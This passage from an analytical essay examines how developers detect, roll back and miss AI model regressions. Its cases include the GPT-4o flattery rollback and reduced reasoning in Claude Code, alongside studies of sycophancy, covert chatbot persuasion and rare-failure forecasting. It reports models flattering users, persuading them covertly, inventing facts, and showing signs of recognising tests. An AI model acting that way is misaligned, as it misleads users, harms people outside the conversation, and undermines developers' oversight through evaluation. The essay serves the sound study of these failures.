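Such comparisons can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. In a later comment, bcherny described five transcripts from a user whose effort setting was high throughout. The model had done no visible reasoning on the turns where it invented facts and had reasoned at length on turns it got right. This suggests that adaptive thinking had allotted too little effort, but the two sets of turns also involved different questions. The user then turned adaptive thinking off and still got poor results, while another user said doing so made a huge difference. Anthropic could have replayed the same turns many times with adaptive thinking on and off, which would have been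 much stronger evidence than either user's experience.

A rollback can also help identify the cause. When a patient develops a rash after starting a drug, a doctor may stop the drug to see whether the rash clears (dechallenge). If it does, the doctor has more reason to suspect the drug, although the rash might have cleared anyway. Giving the drug again (rechallenge) provides stronger evidence but can be dangerous. A developer can run the equivalent test safely by replaying saved conversations on the withdrawn version without showing anyone the answers.

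Dechallenge is informative only if little else changes at the same time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt and began the rollback within about a day, so a fall in complaints would not have shown how much each step helped. Anthropic fixed or rolled back all three of its 2025 faults for some models between September 2 and September 4. Speed was more important than a clean experiment in both cases. A developer with more time could first restore the old version for a random half of users and compare the two halves for a day, but the other half would keep the faulty version during that day.

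The investigators also need to use the same product as the public. In the Claude Code case, an internal experiment and an unrelated display change made it hard to reproduce the loss of reasoning, even when staff tested public builds. Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation by limiting Anthropic engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users, so a developer should make it easy for them to attach a conversation to a complaint.

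### What a rollback costs

A rollback removes an update's improvements along with its faults. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update presumably also removed its fresher data. Returning Claude Code to high effort brought back longer waits and faster use of customers' allowances. The old version may also lack a recent safety fix, so the developer should check what else a rollback would remove.

Switching versions takes time and computing capacity. OpenAI spread its rollback over about a day to avoid causing new problems. The change to the system prompt worked sooner, but it was also a hurried update to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Keeping the old version ready to run, as the sample plan requires, makes a rollback faster but ties up expensive hardware.

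Customers may already depend on the new version. For models that turn out to be dangerous after release, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends agreeing with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, and preparing alternatives for them. It also proposes smaller measures, such as disabling one feature or limiting access for some users. A developer could similarly turn off a faulty memory feature and leave the rest of an update in place. The paper warns that a developer can be discouraged from acting by damage to its reputation, lost income, legal risk and competition. The same pressures apply to an ordinary regression, where the harm to each user is smaller and easier to dismiss.

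A rollback also doesn't undo what has already happened. Programmers who accepted bad code from Claude Code in March still had to find and repair it after the fixes. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23, which compensated them for wasted usage but not for lost work.

The evidence needed for a rollback should depend on these downsides. In September 2025, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the token shortcut's fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the shortcut there anyway. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation that was only slightly less efficient. Restoring high effort in 2026 meant slower responses for users who wanted quick answers, so trying a more visible setting first was reasonable. But most users kept the default, and Anthropic took 34 days to reverse it. A deadline set before the release, such as two weeks for the more visible setting to reduce complaints,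 would have shortened the delay.

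## Regressions the combined procedure would miss

The public knows about the GPT-4o and Claude incidents because users complained. Nobody publishes accounts of regressions they didn't notice, so the documented cases leave out the kinds that are hardest to catch. Several kinds of regression could get past a developer that followed every step of the procedure.

### Harms that users like or don't notice

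Users can't report a regression they don't notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 novices to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed their mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. Participants did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference and the group rated the two as equally helpful and reliable.

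Users may even prefer the worse version. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticized them. Those it sided with felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, but were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Across three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". The study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism.

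A developer that relied on ratings could therefore mistake a fix for a regression. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a model. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored 3.7 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the unmodified model. The most flattering version's ratings did not differ significantly from the unmodified model's, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the most flattering version ended with the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model.

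Some users do notice when a model flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. People caught flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, asking the same question in different ways, or comparing one release with another. Others, including people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. People who post about ChatGPT's faults are probably more alert to them than most users, so the study can't show how many users would report a regression.

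User ratings reveal some harms better than others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-ups than average. Those who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, gave fewer than average, probably because many regretted it.

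As a partial remedy, a developer can have an AI model search a large sample of conversations for such harms, as Sharma and colleagues did with 1.5 million. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a developer would need to grade about 41,000 conversations per version, which is feasible for an AI grader but not for people. Their grader's severity ratings were within one level of human reviewers' ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the grader could still misjudge many severe cases.

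Covert persuasion is also hard to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. After four weeks, the chatbots of a randomly chosen group began arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. After eight more weeks, the group's views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and used it about as often, although everyone was paid to keep using it. Their ratings of whether it was trying to persuade them were only 0.13 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale.

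A developer could detect a difference that small by surveying about 1,300 random users of each version, but it would probably not run the survey if it had ordered the persuasion. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send the chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. Such an audit could miss a chatbot that tailors its arguments to each user. The chatbot in the experiment defended basic income to opponents and attacked it to supporters, so its answers might have looked balanced on average. Auditors would need test accounts with different political histories, and they would have to guess which topic to test.

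### Rare and catastrophic harms

A clean test puts a limit on how common a failure can be. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) = 3 / number of clean trials

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Possible failures a day in 10 million conversations |
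|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The sample plan's 10,000 prompts per behavior therefore could not rule out thousands of failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, since the rule gives only an upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using this limit in a drug's label can make a side effect seem more common than it is.

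The rule also assumes that the trials would have revealed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. An absence of complaints is weaker evidence than a clean test because most people don't complain. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries, where hearing of none from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence than hearing of none from 10%. If one in 100 affected users would report a failure, 300,000 conversations without a report show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000.

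The usual screening rules also require at least three reports. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records or a chatbot helped someone release a toxin, these rules would not flag the problem until three such disasters had been reported. One report would justify an immediate rollback, which might prevent another disaster but would not undo the first. Comparing versions before release would rarely help either, because a developer would need about 3 million trials per version to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 100,000.

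For such harms, a developer needs safeguards that work before anyone detects a regression, such as backups and a rule that a person must approve any irreversible action. The approval rule may become less effective over time, since people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them.

A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in testing may still have a tiny chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt and projects how high the worst prompt's chance will be in a much larger set. It reports that the logarithm of the worst prompt's chance shrinks toward zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

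Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce the harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore learn of a serious risk from a test that produced no harmful answers.

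In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But 34% were too low, and Jones and colleagues warn that such errors give developers "a false sense of security". The method also requires someone to name the harmful behavior in advance and write prompts like those real users will send.

### Harms that build up over time or between agents

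Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for those with a neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users also became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so that result needs repeating.

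Ratings would have been misleading here too, because participants felt more understood by the flattering chatbot as the weeks passed. The sample plan's staged rollout would have reached all users after ten days. A developer could keep a random group on the old version for months, instead of the weeks suggested earlier, and survey both groups about their lives. It would need about 525 answers per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the experiment. But an ordinary update would probably change the model much less than an instruction to flatter does. For an effect a quarter as large, the developer would need about 8,400 answers per group, and it might have replaced both versions before the results were in.

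Without such a group, a slow change is hard to trace to an update. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But it continued gradually for months, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, so the researchers couldn't say whether the new models caused the increase. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a similar problem in an earlier study, which linked longer chatbot use to loneliness but had no control group.

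AI agents that each pass their own tests can also cause harm when they work together. Suppose one agent writes code and leaves a serious bug in 5% of tasks, and a second agent reviews the code and misses 10% of those bugs. Serious bugs then get through in 0.5% of tasks. If an update raised both failure rates by 2 percentage points, which is within the sample plan's usual margin, serious bugs would get through in 0.84% of tasks, about two-thirds more than before. The increase could be much larger if both agents ran on the same model and tended to overlook the same mistakes. A developer can test the agents together, but it can't reproduce every customer's setup, especially when some agents come from other companies.

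### Harms to people who are not users

When a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they are right in a quarrel, the other person is harmed too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after the chatbot criticized them, compared with 50% after it flattered them. The people who didn't get an apology would have had no reason to suspect a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. For example, Claude might say that a user's partner was clearly a narcissist.

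Report screening fails in these cases because the people harmed don't see the conversation. The public reporting system Dai and colleagues propose would help relatives who notice a change in someone they know. It would help less in some of the cases Williams and Scurrell list, such as an AI-generated false criminal accusation against a named person. The accused person may never find out, or may find out too late to identify the model version.

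Testers can represent the absent person by describing the same conflict from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts. The unmodified model told both sides they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the most flattering version did so in 63%. In some conflicts neither side is at fault, but such a rise is a bad sign even if testers don't know who is right. The method doesn't work for harms without two comparable accounts, such as a false accusation.

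### When the developer sets the test and judges the result

Release tests can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this in OpenAI's November 2026 evaluations. Grading real conversations is a partial check, but it would miss rare failures.

A developer can also choose measures that are easy to pass. Naveed and Fain's most flattering version scored 53.6% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 54.3% for the unmodified model. A company that tested only general knowledge would see almost no change in a model whose accuracy under pressure had collapsed. The developer may choose such a test in good faith, because general-knowledge tests are cheap and familiar. Having an outside evaluator approve the measures would help, but evaluators can overlook things too.

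Internal testers may also be too alike. Williams and Scurrell argue that teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals look for the failures they can imagine, and that a manipulative prompt they would recognize may seem like ordinary conversation to a child. They cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. Testers with other backgrounds, such as child psychologists, could help, but no panel can represent every user.

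A correct alarm doesn't help if the company overrides it, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update. According to Williams and Scurrell, companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible, and competition shortens the time for testing. A company that acts on an alarm about flattery could also lose users, since people are more likely to return to a flattering model. An automatic rollback trigger makes an alarm harder to ignore, but the company can still blame bad data or amend the plan.

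These problems are worse when the developer holds the complaints, chooses the grader and decides which version is the baseline, because outsiders can't check whether an update passed. Developers do sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they published their study of Claude, and the team released its grading instructions so that others could repeat the measurements. But only a company with access to the conversations can repeat them, and it can keep the results private. A regulator could require developers to let outside graders check a random sample of conversations. This would raise privacy concerns, and the graders would still depend on the developer to draw the sample honestly.

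### Better than informal judgment, or false assurance

Defenders of the procedure can reply that informal judgment has the same blind spots. A manager who releases an update because it seems good won't detect dependence or a one-in-a-million failure either. With a change plan, the company must at least decide what it will accept before it sees the results, and it keeps records that later show which tests missed a problem. Every regression the procedure catches is a gain, as long as the procedure doesn't make anyone less careful.

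Critics doubt that last condition. Suppose a company releases ten updates a year and two of them make the model worse. A procedure that catches half of all regressions would let only one through. If the company then felt safe enough to release 30 updates a year, six would make the model worse and three would get through, compared with two before it had a procedure. Users would also get more improvements, but many of the regressions that got through would be hard for people to notice.

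A label saying that a chatbot had passed a flattery test might also make users less careful. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The label could make the chatbot seem more objective and so make any remaining flattery more harmful, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Testing is still worth doing, even though a pass may give false assurance and shouldn't be treated as proof of safety. With each result, a developer could publish a list of the harms it didn't test for and the highest failure rate the test can't rule out. "No failures in 10,000 trials" would then appear beside "up to 3,000 failures a day remain possible". Few users would read this, but business customers and regulators might.
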